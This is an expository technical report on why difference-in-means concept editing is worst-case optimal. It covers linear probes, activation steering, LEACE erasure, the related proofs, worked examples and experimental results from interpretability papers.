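# Nora Belrose's argument that difference-in-means concept editing is worst-case optimal

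## Reading, steering and erasing concepts before the argument

Difference-in-means concept editing changes how a neural network handles a concept, such as truth or gender, by pushing the network's internal state along one fixed direction. This direction is the mean internal state over inputs that have the concept minus the mean over inputs that lack it. In late 2023 Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, published a short post proving that this direction has the best guaranteed effect when nobody knows how the network represents the concept.

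Belrose wrote the post to explain two results from the same year. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (*LEACE*, 2023) had worked out what it takes to delete a concept from a network's internal state so that no linear classifier can find it. Marks and Tegmark (*The Geometry of Truth*, 2023) had made language models treat false statements as true by adding a vector to their internal state.

### Activations and probes

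A language model represents text as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, explain that the model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and maps each token to a vector that encodes its possible meanings. A stack of layers then updates every vector based on the surrounding text. In their example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. A last step turns the vectors into probabilities for the next token.

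An activation, written x, is the vector that a network computes at one layer for one input. Its length depends on the model and is 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, according to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026). Researchers often take x from the residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its output vector. A researcher can add a vector to this sum in the same way.

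Researchers train a linear probe to find out whether x contains a concept. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced this tool. The probe multiplies each number in x by a weight, sums the products and adds an offset, which gives the score w·x + b. A positive score counts as "concept present". The probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary, and the weight vector w is perpendicular to this boundary.

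Probes can be more accurate than the model's own answers. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a probe on each attention head of the model LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. Many of the probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They put the gap between the accuracy of the probes and that of the model's answers at 40%. High probe accuracy shows only that someone with labels can extract the concept from x. Testing whether the model uses the concept requires an intervention.

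### Steering and erasing

Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations x while the model runs: x′ = x + a·u, where u is a unit vector and a sets the strength. A positive a pushes the model towards the concept and a negative a pushes it away (*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, 2026). The practice rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes high-level concepts approximately as directions in activation space. If the hypothesis holds, the main task in steering is choosing u.

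Concept erasure instead changes the activations so that a given class of classifiers can no longer read the concept from them. Researchers use it for fairness, for example when a hiring tool should not use gender, and for interpretability, by removing a concept and observing how the model's behaviour changes. In one test, Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the vectors that BERT, an older language model, produced for short biographies. A classifier trained to predict each person's profession from those vectors was still right 77.3% of the time, compared with 79.3% before the erasure.

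### Three candidate directions

Suppose a researcher has a set of activations labeled z = 1 where the concept is present and z = 0 where it is absent. The mean activations of the two classes are μ₁ and μ₀. At least three directions could then be called "the direction of the concept".

The simplest is the mean difference, δ = μ₁ − μ₀, which takes no training.

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, supplies another. It looks for the weights w and offset b that minimise the average of

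−[ z log σ(w·x + b) + (1 − z) log(1 − σ(w·x + b)) ], with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The function σ turns the score into a probability. The whole expression is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. There is no general formula for the best w, so a computer finds it by repeated small adjustments.

The discriminant direction is Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the within-class covariance, which measures how the coordinates of the activations vary together after each activation's class mean is subtracted. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks δ along directions in which activations vary a lot within each class and stretches it along directions in which they vary little. The resulting vector gives the weights of linear discriminant analysis, a classification method that dates back to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1936.

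With unlimited data, logistic regression finds the discriminant direction if both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance Σ. In that case, the logarithm of the odds that x belongs to the positive class equals δᵀΣ⁻¹x plus a constant. Logistic regression fits log-odds that are linear in x, so its weights point along Σ⁻¹δ. Marks and Tegmark include a proof. The choice is therefore between δ and a version of δ corrected for the other variation in the data. The two directions coincide if activations vary equally in all directions, but activations in language models do not.

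Researchers have used both mean differences and trained probes' weights as steering vectors. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), for instance, computes one of each, using 50 positive and 50 negative samples per vector. By January 2026 the mean difference had become the most widely used method, according to *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026).

### The equal-means theorem

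The mean difference has a special status in erasure because of a theorem in *LEACE*. No linear predictor can beat the best constant guess under any convex loss if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. A constant guess gives every input the same score. A convex loss, such as cross-entropy, is a penalty whose graph never bends downwards.

Equal means are enough to ensure that, under a convex loss, a linear predictor does no better than giving every input the same score. Because the predictor is linear, its average score over a class is its score at the class mean, so equal means give both classes the same average score. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over each class is at least the loss from giving every input that score.

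Equal means are also necessary. With two classes, one can see this by starting from the best constant guess under cross-entropy. It has w = 0 and gives every input the probability p, the share of positive examples. At that point the slope of the expected loss with respect to w is

E[(p − z)x] = −p(1 − p)δ.

If the means differ, this slope is not zero, and a small step of w in the direction of δ lowers the loss. Some linear predictor therefore beats the constant guess. (The very first improvement on total ignorance lies along the mean difference, even though the fully trained probe usually ends up pointing elsewhere.)

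An edit of the form x → Px + c, where P is a matrix and c is a vector, changes the difference between the class means from δ to Pδ. It therefore hides a two-valued concept from all linear predictors if and only if Pδ = 0. Many matrices satisfy this condition, and the LEACE method picks the one that changes the activations least. Nonlinear predictors may still detect the concept. For example, if one class formed a cluster and the other a ring around it, their means would coincide, but a curved boundary would still separate them.

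### Why logistic regression tilts away from a feature

The theorem concerns deletion and does not establish which vector to add for steering. Li and colleagues had compared several in June 2023. Their method shifts the outputs of selected attention heads in LLaMA-7B each time the model produces a token. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The score rewards answers that are both true and informative, so a model cannot score well by declining to answer.

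The model scored 30.5% without intervention, and shifting along a random direction gave 31.2%. Shifting along the trained probes' weights raised the score to 34.8%, and shifting along the mean difference, called "mass mean shift", raised it to 42.3%. The authors tuned the strength separately for each direction. At its best strength, the mean shift also disturbed the model's ordinary next-token predictions more than the probe weights did (a divergence of 0.27 against 0.06). Some of its lead may come from the model tolerating a stronger shift in that direction.

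Marks and Tegmark offered a geometric explanation of why a trained probe might be the worse choice. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, the two directions are not perpendicular, and the unrelated feature varies independently of whether a statement is true. Scores taken along the truth direction then vary with the unrelated feature too. Logistic regression reduces this effect by tilting w away from the unrelated feature's direction, which also tilts w away from the truth direction.

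In a two-dimensional example, true and false statements differ on average by δ = (2, 0), so truth lies along the horizontal axis. Sentence length shifts activations along (1, 1) with variance 4, independently of truth, and each coordinate has independent noise of variance 1. The within-class covariance Σ then has 5 on the diagonal and 4 off it, and Σ⁻¹δ points along (5, −4), about 39 degrees from the truth axis. With normal distributions and equally many true and false statements, a classifier along (5, −4) labels 77% of them correctly, compared with 67% for one along δ. The (5, −4) direction is the better probe because it is nearly perpendicular to (1, 1), so sentence length hardly affects the score. It is a worse edit because a step of (5, −4) combines nine units along the truth axis with −4 times the sentence-length direction (1, 1), whereas a step along δ changes only truth.

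Neuroscientists had met the same problem in brain scans. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2014) discussed when one can interpret a linear model's weights in terms of the underlying brain processes. A classifier's weights depend on correlations among the measurements as well as on the signal. The remedy, which *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* restates, is to multiply the weights by the covariance of the data. This correction turns the discriminant direction back into the direction of δ. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, report the same discrepancy for their own language-model probes, so they built the directions for their edits from class means instead of probe weights.

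This picture holds only if the other feature is uncorrelated with truth in the data. If longer sentences in the sample were more often true, δ would also partly reflect sentence length. Marks and Tegmark suspected a similar problem in their own data. In the model, true and false statements such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan" separated along one direction, and their negations separated along another, perhaps because the early layers computed how closely the city and the country are associated. Close association correlates with truth in plain statements but with falsehood in negated ones, so its contribution to the mean difference largely cancels when the training data include both.

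### Making a model treat false statements as true

To compare how well different probes' directions steer a model, Marks and Tegmark built prompts with two statements about Spanish words, labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for the model to label. While the model processed the third statement, they added a probe's direction to its activations at a small group of positions if the statement was false, and subtracted it if the statement was true. They scaled each direction so that adding it would move the average false statement to the average true one on that probe's own score, so no probe could gain an advantage merely from a larger shift on that score.

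They measured the outcome through D, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. For false statements the effect is

(D after the edit − D before) / (D for true statements − D before).

A value of 0 means the edit did nothing, and a value of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. The probes were trained on statements about cities, so the Spanish test also shows whether a direction carries over to a new subject. The comparison included contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without truth labels by looking for one along which statements and their opposites lie far apart.

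The figures below come from the August 2024 version of the paper and are for LLaMA-2, a model family Meta released in 2023. Belrose's post cited the 2023 version, whose experiments used LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-2-13B.

| Training statements | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | .13 | .19 | .55 | .99 |
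| Cities | Mean difference | .77 | .90 | .58 | .89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | .33 | .52 | .61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Contrast-consistent search | .31 | .73 | .55 | .96 |
| Cities and negations | Mean difference | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference had a much stronger effect than the other probes' directions, although the probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how strongly its direction affected the model. In the 70-billion-parameter model the gap was smaller, and logistic regression was slightly better at making the model treat true statements as false. The mean difference also did better at 13B in experiments with number comparisons ("fifty-one is larger than..."), but using a mixture of "larger" and "smaller" statements cut its false-to-true effect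 from .71 to .26. Marks and Tegmark could not explain why adding the opposite statements helped with cities and hurt with numbers.

One control experiment makes all these figures harder to interpret. Marks and Tegmark also took the mean difference between passages with a likely last word and passages with an unlikely one, using a dataset without truth labels. Adding that vector to the 13B model's activations produced a false-to-true effect of .70, even though probes trained on the same passages classified truth poorly. They noted that truth and probability were strongly correlated (.95) in the Spanish test statements, but still listed the result among their open questions. Evidently, a researcher can change a model's true/false judgments using labels for a concept that is only related to the intended one. Belrose's post starts from this kind of problem, where the labels may be noisy or the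 model may rely on a related concept of its own.

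## The argument of late 2023, step by step

Belrose's argument concerns a researcher who has labels Z for a concept but does not know how the model represents it. Some of the labels may be wrong, and the model may rely on a related concept, Z′, instead. If the concept is truth, for example, human misconceptions may bias the labels, or the model may rely on something that merely correlates with truth. The EleutherAI post probably appeared in December 2023, because it describes *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and Belrose, 2 December 2023) as recent.

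Random errors in the labels do little harm. If a fixed share of labels, less than half, is wrong regardless of the activation, each labelled class is a mixture of the two true classes, so the mean difference δ gets shorter but keeps its direction. With equal classes and a tenth of the labels wrong, δ keeps 80% of its length. Systematic errors are more serious because they can change δ's direction, and the mean difference for Z′ may point in yet another direction.

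### What the researcher assumes about the model

Belrose assumes that the model reads Z′ through a linear function

η(x) = β·x + α,

where the weights β and the offset α are unknown. A steering step a·u changes the readout by a(β·u). If the researcher knew β, the choice of u would be easy: by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, β·u is largest when u points along β. Without knowing β, the researcher can only look for a direction that works acceptably for every β that the model might plausibly have.

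Three definitions make "plausibly" precise. The trivially attainable loss, L_τ, is the lowest expected loss on the labels Z that a constant score can achieve. With two equally common classes and cross-entropy loss, the best constant prediction is 50%, and L_τ is log 2, or about 0.693. An admissible predictor is a linear predictor whose expected loss on Z is strictly lower than L_τ. A monotonic loss never rises when the score of a positive example goes up, and never falls when the score of a negative example goes up. Cross-entropy is monotonic, and so is the hinge loss used in support vector machines, which for a score η is max(0, 1 − η) for a positive example and max(0, 1 + η) for a negative one.

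Belrose's central assumption is that the model's readout η is admissible for the researcher's labels Z. This means that the function that best predicts the model's own concept must also predict Z at least slightly better than a constant guess.

### Theorem 1: every admissible readout leans towards δ

For any convex, monotonic loss, every admissible readout satisfies β·δ > 0, so β makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the mean difference δ. If m₁ and m₀ are the average scores of the positive and negative examples, then β·δ = m₁ − m₀. The theorem therefore means that an admissible readout gives positive examples a higher average score than negative ones.

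The proof is by contradiction. Suppose β·δ ≤ 0, so that m₁ ≤ m₀. The overall average score m is a weighted average of the two, so m₁ ≤ m ≤ m₀. Write L(s, 1) and L(s, 0) for the loss from giving the score s to a positive and a negative example. Then

E[L(η, Z)] ≥ P(Z=1)·L(m₁, 1) + P(Z=0)·L(m₀, 0)

≥ P(Z=1)·L(m, 1) + P(Z=0)·L(m, 0)

≥ L_τ.

The first line follows from Jensen's inequality, as in the equal-means theorem. The second follows from monotonicity, because moving the positive class from m₁ up to m and the negative class from m₀ down to m cannot increase the loss of either class. Both classes now have score m, so the predictor is a constant guess, and no constant guess has a loss below L_τ. The original readout was therefore not admissible.

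Admissibility depends on loss rather than accuracy, so a readout can be very accurate without being admissible. Suppose that 90% of positive examples score +1, the other 10% score −20, and all negative examples score −1. With equal classes and a threshold of zero, this readout is right 95% of the time. But the positive examples average −1.1, which is below the negative examples' −1, so β·δ is negative and a step along δ lowers the readout instead of raising it. A convex loss excludes such readouts by giving enough weight to the extreme errors. Belrose does not discuss these cases in the post.

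### Theorem 2: every direction that leans towards δ is possible

Conversely, if β·δ > 0, then cβ·x + α is admissible for some positive factor c and some offset α. Belrose calls c and α Platt scaling parameters, after a standard method for converting a classifier's scores into probabilities.

To see why, start from the best constant guess α*, where c = 0, and ask what happens to the expected loss when c increases slightly. Let L′ be the slope of the loss with respect to the score. The slope of the expected loss with respect to c is

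P(Z=1)·L′(α*, 1)·(β·μ₁) + P(Z=0)·L′(α*, 0)·(β·μ₀).

Since α* is the best constant, a small change in the offset brings no improvement, and so

P(Z=1)·L′(α*, 1) + P(Z=0)·L′(α*, 0) = 0.

Substituting this into the previous expression reduces it to P(Z=1)·L′(α*, 1)·(β·δ). Under cross-entropy, L′(α*, 1) is negative, so the whole product is negative and a small positive c brings the loss below L_τ. This argument takes the calculation that proved one half of the equal-means theorem and extends it to other losses.

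Belrose's proof starts from the best-fitting c and α and shows that c cannot be zero or negative. This leaves a small gap under cross-entropy when β separates the classes perfectly, because increasing c then always lowers the loss, so no best-fitting values exist. The theorem still holds in that case, since such a readout is admissible after scaling. The last line of the proof also drops the factor P(Z=1)·L′(α*, 1), which matters only if that factor is zero.

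Together, the two theorems show that the researcher can infer from the assumption only that the direction of β lies somewhere in the half-space on δ's side.

### Theorem 3: δ is the safest step

Belrose then asks which unit vector u gives the best result in the worst case. For each u, consider the change β·u that a unit step causes in every admissible readout, and take the infimum of these changes, meaning the largest number that none of them falls below. Theorem 3 is that the direction with the highest infimum is

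u* = δ/|δ|.

Decision theorists call this a maximin choice.

In the post's proof, Belrose splits β into a part along δ and a part perpendicular to it:

β·u = b(δ·u) + β⊥·u.

By Theorem 1, b is positive, so the first term is largest when u points along δ. The second term depends on β⊥, which the researcher knows nothing about. If u has any component perpendicular to δ, β⊥ could point against that component and be long enough to make β·u arbitrarily negative. Only a u with no perpendicular component avoids this, which leaves δ/|δ|.

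### An example in two dimensions

The post contains no worked example, but a small one shows what is at stake. Suppose that the two classes are equally large and normally distributed, with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and within-class covariance

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]].

The mean difference is δ = (2, 0), and the discriminant direction is Σ⁻¹δ = (2, −2). The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, but its noise is correlated with the first's, so subtracting the second coordinate makes the score more reliable. A probe along Σ⁻¹δ is right 84% of the time, compared with 76% for a probe along δ.

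A model's readout of its own concept is not necessarily the one that best predicts the researcher's labels. If Z′ also involves the second coordinate, the readout's weights might point along (1, 2). This readout classifies the researcher's labels with 62% accuracy. Once scaled down, it is admissible under Theorem 2 because (1, 2)·(2, 0) = 2 is positive. The table shows how much three possible readouts change after a unit step along δ and after a unit step along the discriminant direction.

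| Model's weights β | Accuracy on the labels | Change from a step along δ | Change from a step along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 62% | +1.00 | −0.71 |
| (1, 0) | 76% | +1.00 | +0.71 |
| (1, −1) | 84% | +1.00 | +1.41 |

Scaling the weights changes the size of these effects but not their signs. The discriminant direction is the best choice if the model reads the concept the same way the best probe does, where it beats δ by 1.41 to 1. But for the readout along (1, 2), using it to strengthen the concept would weaken it instead. A step along δ has the right sign in all three rows. The case for δ therefore depends on how much the researcher worries about a readout like the one in the first row.

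### Repairing the proof of Theorem 3

The proof in the post lets β⊥ grow without limit while the readout stays admissible. Under cross-entropy this is impossible if the classes overlap in every direction, a flaw that Belrose does not address. Larger weights make the readout's mistakes more confident, and the penalty for a confident mistake grows roughly in proportion to the score, so the expected loss eventually exceeds L_τ. In the example, the readout with weights 0.4·(1, 2) has an expected loss of about 0.681, just under the 0.693 of a constant guess. With weights 0.5·(1, 2) the loss is about 0.718, so the readout is no longer admissible.

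The theorem still holds, but it needs a different proof. For any direction u, the worst case is at most zero. Mixing any admissible readout η with the best constant guess α* gives tη + (1 − t)α*, where t is between 0 and 1. By convexity, the loss of the mixture is at most t times the loss of η plus (1 − t) times L_τ, which is still below L_τ. The mixture is therefore admissible. Its weights are tβ, so the effect of any step approaches zero as t does.

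A step along δ achieves this upper limit because, by Theorem 1, its effect is positive for every admissible readout. Its worst case is zero, since the effects can be arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it.

Every other direction does worse. For a unit vector u that differs from δ/|δ|, consider the weights

β = δ/|δ| − u.

The dot product of the weights β with δ/|δ| is 1 − u·δ/|δ|, which is positive, so by Theorem 2 there is an admissible readout along β. The dot product of β with u is the negative of this, so a step along u moves that readout the wrong way. For the discriminant direction in the example, this construction gives weights along roughly (1, 2.4), close to the readout in the table's first row. Therefore δ/|δ| is the only direction that never moves an admissible readout the wrong way.

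### Hinge loss and unequal classes

Theorem 2 assumes that L′(α*, 1), the slope of the loss at the best constant guess, is nonzero. Cross-entropy always meets this condition when both classes occur. Hinge loss can violate it, even though Belrose lists it among the losses that the theorems cover.

Suppose that 90% of the examples are positive. The best constant score under hinge loss is 1, where the loss on positive examples reaches zero. Raising a positive example's score above 1 doesn't reduce the loss further, but lowering it below 1 increases the loss. A readout that varies around 1 therefore adds loss on the positive examples, and may not reduce the loss on the much smaller number of negative examples enough to offset it.

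Rifkin, Pontil and Verri (1999), in *A Note on Support Vector Machine Degeneracy*, worked out when training with hinge loss sets all the classifier's weights to zero. This happens exactly when one can give each example in the larger class a weight between 0 and 1 so that these weights add up to the size of the smaller class and the weighted mean equals the smaller class's mean. The condition does not depend on how heavily errors are penalized.

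Applying this condition to the scores along a single β gives a threshold for Theorem 2. With a 90/10 split, the weights must add up to one ninth of the larger class. If the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, the most extreme ninth of the larger class averages about 1.7 standard deviations from that class's mean. So if the two class means are less than about 1.7 standard deviations apart, no choice of c and α makes the readout admissible, even when β·δ > 0.

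Rifkin and colleagues thought the requirements so strict that "one should never expect to encounter them in practice". They were considering the whole training problem, where the condition has to hold for the full vectors. Theorem 2 is easier to break, because a single β with heavily overlapping scores is enough to break it.

Theorem 1 still holds for hinge loss, so δ still moves every admissible readout the right way, but it may no longer be the only optimal direction. Suppose the classes have a 90/10 split, activations vary equally in all directions, and the class means are two standard deviations apart. Only readouts within about 31 degrees of δ are then admissible, and every step within about 58 degrees of δ moves all of them the right way. These directions tie with δ, each with a worst case of zero. If the means are less than 1.7 standard deviations apart, no readout is admissible, so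 the guarantee applies to none. The problem disappears when the classes are equally large, because the weights must all be 1 and the condition reduces to equal class means.

### A guarantee of sign but not of size

A worst case of zero means that the researcher can be sure of the sign of the effect but not of any minimum size. One reason is that an admissible readout can have arbitrarily small weights. Fixing the length of β would still leave the worst case at zero, because β can also be nearly perpendicular to δ. With β = (0.01, 0.99995), which has a length of 1, a unit step along δ changes the readout by only 0.01, while a unit step along β would change it by 1.

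The size of the effect depends on how well the readout already distinguishes the labelled classes. Adding all of δ, instead of a unit step, raises the readout by β·δ, which equals the gap between the two classes' average scores. This gap may be small if the model's concept is only loosely related to the labels. A longer step can make up for a small effect but can't correct its sign.

This limits how much Theorem 3 can explain about Marks and Tegmark's experiments. In their main comparison, the directions from logistic regression also shifted the models' average answers the right way. The mean difference stood out because its effect was larger, and the theorem does not predict the size of the effect.

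## How strong the guarantee is, and what holds for erasure

The guarantee that a step along δ never moves an admissible readout the wrong way holds only under conditions that real models and datasets may not meet. The EleutherAI post states some of these conditions, such as a linear readout and a two-valued concept, and leaves others implicit.

### What the guarantee assumes

For a linear readout, a step along δ adds the same amount, β·δ, to the score of every input, including inputs unlike any in the dataset. For a curved readout, the effect of a step can depend on the input. Suppose a model's score for a concept is −(x₁ − 1)², which peaks at x₁ = 1, the average position of the positive examples. A step of length 1 in the positive direction raises the score of an activation at x₁ = −1 from −4 to −1, but lowers the score of one at x₁ = 1 from 0 to −1. If a model has several linear readouts,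 Theorem 1 applies to each admissible one separately, so δ moves all of their scores in the intended direction.

With more than two classes, it is unclear which mean difference to use. Suppose texts of low, medium and high quality are equally common and have mean activations of 0, 1 and 3 along one axis. The mean for "medium" minus the mean for the other two classes is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so moving low-quality texts in that direction takes them further from "medium". The researcher can pick two classes and use the difference between their means, but the guarantee then covers only readouts that are admissible for that pair.

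The labels must also carry some signal about the model's own concept. Under cross-entropy, and apart from the scale of the weights, the readout's average score only has to be higher for positive labels than for negative ones. A badly chosen dataset can still fail this condition. Marks and Tegmark suspected that their models computed how closely a city and a country are associated. If a researcher collected only negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", the true ones would tend to pair a city with a country it is only weakly associated with. A step along δ would then lower a readout of association instead of raising it.

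The theorem uses the true class means, but a researcher has only sample averages. With 50 examples per class, sampling error typically shifts the measured gap between a readout's average scores by about 0.2 standard deviations (√(1/50 + 1/50)). The step then has the right sign about 98% of the time if the true gap is 0.4 standard deviations, but only about 69% of the time if it is 0.1. Strictly, any error in the direction of δ breaks the worst-case guarantee, because no other direction is safe for every admissible readout.

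Sampling error also adds a lot of irrelevant movement in high dimensions. Suppose activations have 4,096 independent coordinates with variance 1, and the class means lie 4 units apart. The mean difference estimated from 50 examples per class would typically point about 73 degrees away from δ. Adding it would still move activations about 4 units along δ, but also nearly 13 units in a random direction.

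Theorem 3 does not penalize such side effects. It compares steps of equal length only by their effect on the readout. The guaranteed effect of a step along δ is zero, so if even a small penalty for disturbing the model were subtracted, the best choice in the worst case would be not to edit at all. A researcher can therefore use the theorem to choose the direction of an edit, but not to decide whether to make one.

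### Why the coordinate system does not matter

The sign guarantee survives any invertible linear change of coordinates, such as rescaling or slanting the axes. If y = Ax, the mean difference becomes Aδ, which describes the same movement in the new coordinates. The readout's weights become A⁻ᵀβ, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A, so that the readout gives each input the same score as before. The effect of the step is then

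(A⁻ᵀβ)·(Aδ) = β·δ.

Probe weights, by contrast, define a measuring function, so using them as a displacement gives a result that depends on the units. In the two-dimensional example, a step along the discriminant direction (1, −1) lowers the readout with weights (1, 2). If we double the scale of the second coordinate, the best probe's weights become proportional to (1, −½), and a step along them corresponds to (1, −¼) in the old coordinates. This step raises the same readout, since 1 − 2·¼ = ½, even though the data and the model have not changed.

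A common way to estimate how many dimensions a concept occupies is to train a probe, delete its weight direction from the activations, and repeat until new probes fail. This count has the same dependence. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) shows that it can change from one to two for the same one-dimensional concept. Slanting the axes changed the results, but rotating them did not. The paper proves that the dependence disappears if the procedure measures lengths with the data's covariance.

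### A stronger assumption leads to a regularised probe

The worst case for δ is zero partly because an admissible readout may beat the constant guess by an arbitrarily small amount. The derivation below instead assumes that the readout's loss is at least ε below the trivially attainable loss L_τ. Belrose does not consider this assumption, and the derivation is original to this report.

Let K be the set of weights β that achieve the required loss with some offset. K is convex because the loss is convex, and it does not contain zero. Under cross-entropy with overlapping classes it has a single shortest vector, β*. Every β in K satisfies

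β·β* ≥ |β*|²,

since otherwise a small move from β* towards β would give a shorter vector in K. A unit step along β* therefore raises every allowed readout by at least |β*|. No other unit step guarantees as much, because β* is itself an allowed readout and responds most strongly to a step along its own direction. The maximin direction is thus that of β*, and the guarantee now has a size as well as a sign.

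Finding the shortest weights that reach a given loss is the same problem as training a probe with an L2 penalty, which means minimising the expected loss plus λ|β|². A small ε corresponds to a heavy penalty λ. Near β = 0 the loss falls fastest along δ, so the direction of β* tends to δ as ε shrinks. As ε approaches the largest improvement that any linear probe can achieve, the penalty vanishes and β* tends to the best probe. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance Σ, every direction in between has the form

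(Σ + κI)⁻¹δ,

where I is the identity matrix and κ falls from infinity to zero as ε grows. In the two-dimensional example, this gives:

| Required margin ε | Maximin direction | Angle from δ | Guaranteed effect of a unit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | (1, 0) | 0° | Close to 0 |
| 0.08 | (10, −1) | 6° | 0.17 |
| 0.22 | (2, −1) | 27° | 0.77 |
| 0.34 (the maximum) | (1, −1) | 45° | 2.83 |

The discriminant direction moves the readout along (1, 2) the wrong way, but that readout can't beat the constant guess by more than about 0.05. Requiring a margin of 0.08 therefore excludes it. Even with that readout excluded, the safest direction is only 6 degrees from δ.

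These results depend on measuring the length of a step in the original coordinates. If length is instead measured relative to the variation within each class, a step counts as longer in directions where activations vary little. This is equivalent to using coordinates in which Σ is the identity matrix, where (Σ + κI)⁻¹δ points along the mean difference for every κ. For normal classes, δ is then the maximin direction at every margin. The choice between δ and a probe therefore depends both on how well the model's readout must predict the labels and on whether steps in low-variance directions should count as longer.

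### Erasing with the least change

For a two-valued concept, the affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed shift) that *LEACE* uses to hide the concept with the smallest mean squared change is

x′ = x − δ·[δᵀS⁻¹(x − μ)] / (δᵀS⁻¹δ),

where μ is the overall mean and S is the total covariance, which includes the difference between the classes. The vector S⁻¹δ points the same way as the discriminant direction Σ⁻¹δ. LEACE therefore uses the discriminant direction to measure how far to move each activation, and moves it along δ. The formula describes the same edit in any linear coordinate system.

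Earlier methods used an orthogonal projection, which measures along δ as well as moving along it. This removes more than necessary if other coordinates are correlated with the ones it deletes. A follow-up post from EleutherAI introduces a third method, Oracle LEACE, for cases in which the true label of every input is available. It shifts each activation by

(P(Z=1) − Z)δ.

With equal classes, this moves positive examples by −½δ and negative examples by +½δ, so that their means meet in the middle. In the two-dimensional example, where S = [[3, 1], [1, 1]], the three methods give:

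| Method | Edited activation | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | (0, x₂) | 3 |
| LEACE | (x₂, x₂) | 2 |
| Oracle LEACE | (x₁ − 1, x₂) if positive, (x₁ + 1, x₂) if negative | 1 |

LEACE replaces the first coordinate with the second, which has the same mean in both classes. The two coordinates are correlated, so some of the first coordinate's other information survives.

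The difference matters in language models. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA-7B. Next-token loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with a method based on orthogonal projection. Erasing random directions left the loss at 0.69. They concluded that using only the orthogonal method would have exaggerated how much the model relies on parts of speech. However, LEACE's projection can lengthen activations. In the two-dimensional example, it turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). At some layers of some models, activations grew until the output was invalid, which Belrose and colleagues fixed by mixing in some of the orthogonal projection.

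Oracle LEACE can make a concept easier for nonlinear classifiers to read. Suppose an activation is a single number, equal to 1 for 75% of positive examples and 25% of negative ones, and 0 otherwise. Before the edit, the best classifier is right 75% of the time if the classes are of equal size. Since δ = 0.5, Oracle LEACE then moves the positive examples to −0.25 and 0.75, and the negative ones to 0.25 and 1.25. The means are now equal, but a nonlinear classifier can classify every example correctly from its value.

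In preliminary experiments described in the follow-up post, deep networks trained from scratch on Oracle-edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI therefore recommends the method mainly for frozen models, which can't learn to exploit the traces the edit leaves. Ordinary LEACE doesn't use the labels of the inputs it edits, so it can't add information about those labels.

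LEACE and Oracle LEACE make all linear predictors fail while changing the activations as little as possible on average. Theorem 3 instead gives a worst-case guarantee, identifying the safest fixed step for one unknown readout. The vector δ appears in both results because it is the difference that any linear predictor can exploit.

### Other least-change arguments for the mean difference

Steering with δ also makes the smallest change needed to match the class means, provided that the researcher knows which inputs to edit. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) looked for the affine edit that moves one class's mean onto the other's with the least mean squared change, leaving the second class untouched. The best edit adds the difference between the means to every activation in the first class, because the average displacement must equal that difference and any variation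 around the average increases the mean squared change. *Representation Surgery* describes Belrose's concurrent result as similar, although Belrose uses the maximin criterion.

Singh and colleagues also solved the problem when the two classes must end up with the same covariance as well. This solution stretches or compresses the activations in addition to shifting them. If the covariances were already equal, it only shifts the activations by the difference in means.

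A common steering method removes each activation's component along the mean difference. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that this erases the concept with the least change to the activations if the data are standardised, with zero mean and equal variance in every direction. LEACE supplies the correction needed for other data.

Their own method, MidSteer, replaces one concept with another. Write c₁ and c₂ for the covariances of the activations with the labels of the two concepts. Each is a positive multiple of that concept's mean difference. For a single pair of concepts, the edit is

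x′ = x + (c₂ − c₁)·[c₁ᵀS⁻¹(x − μ)] / (c₁ᵀS⁻¹c₁).

Setting c₂ to zero gives LEACE. As in LEACE, mean differences determine where activations move and the inverse covariance determines how far.

In one test of replacing toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat, plain steering, which subtracts a multiple of the component along the mean difference, barely changed the toxicity score at strength 3 (from 0.371 to 0.369). At strength 5 it still did not reduce toxicity, and the score for preserving unrelated concepts such as creativity and mathematics fell from 8.46 to 3.11. MidSteer at strength 5 cut toxicity to 0.281 and kept the unrelated score at 8.48. The strengths are not directly comparable between methods, but Theorem 3 does not account for side effects like the damage plain steering did to unrelated concepts.

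### What linear erasure leaves behind

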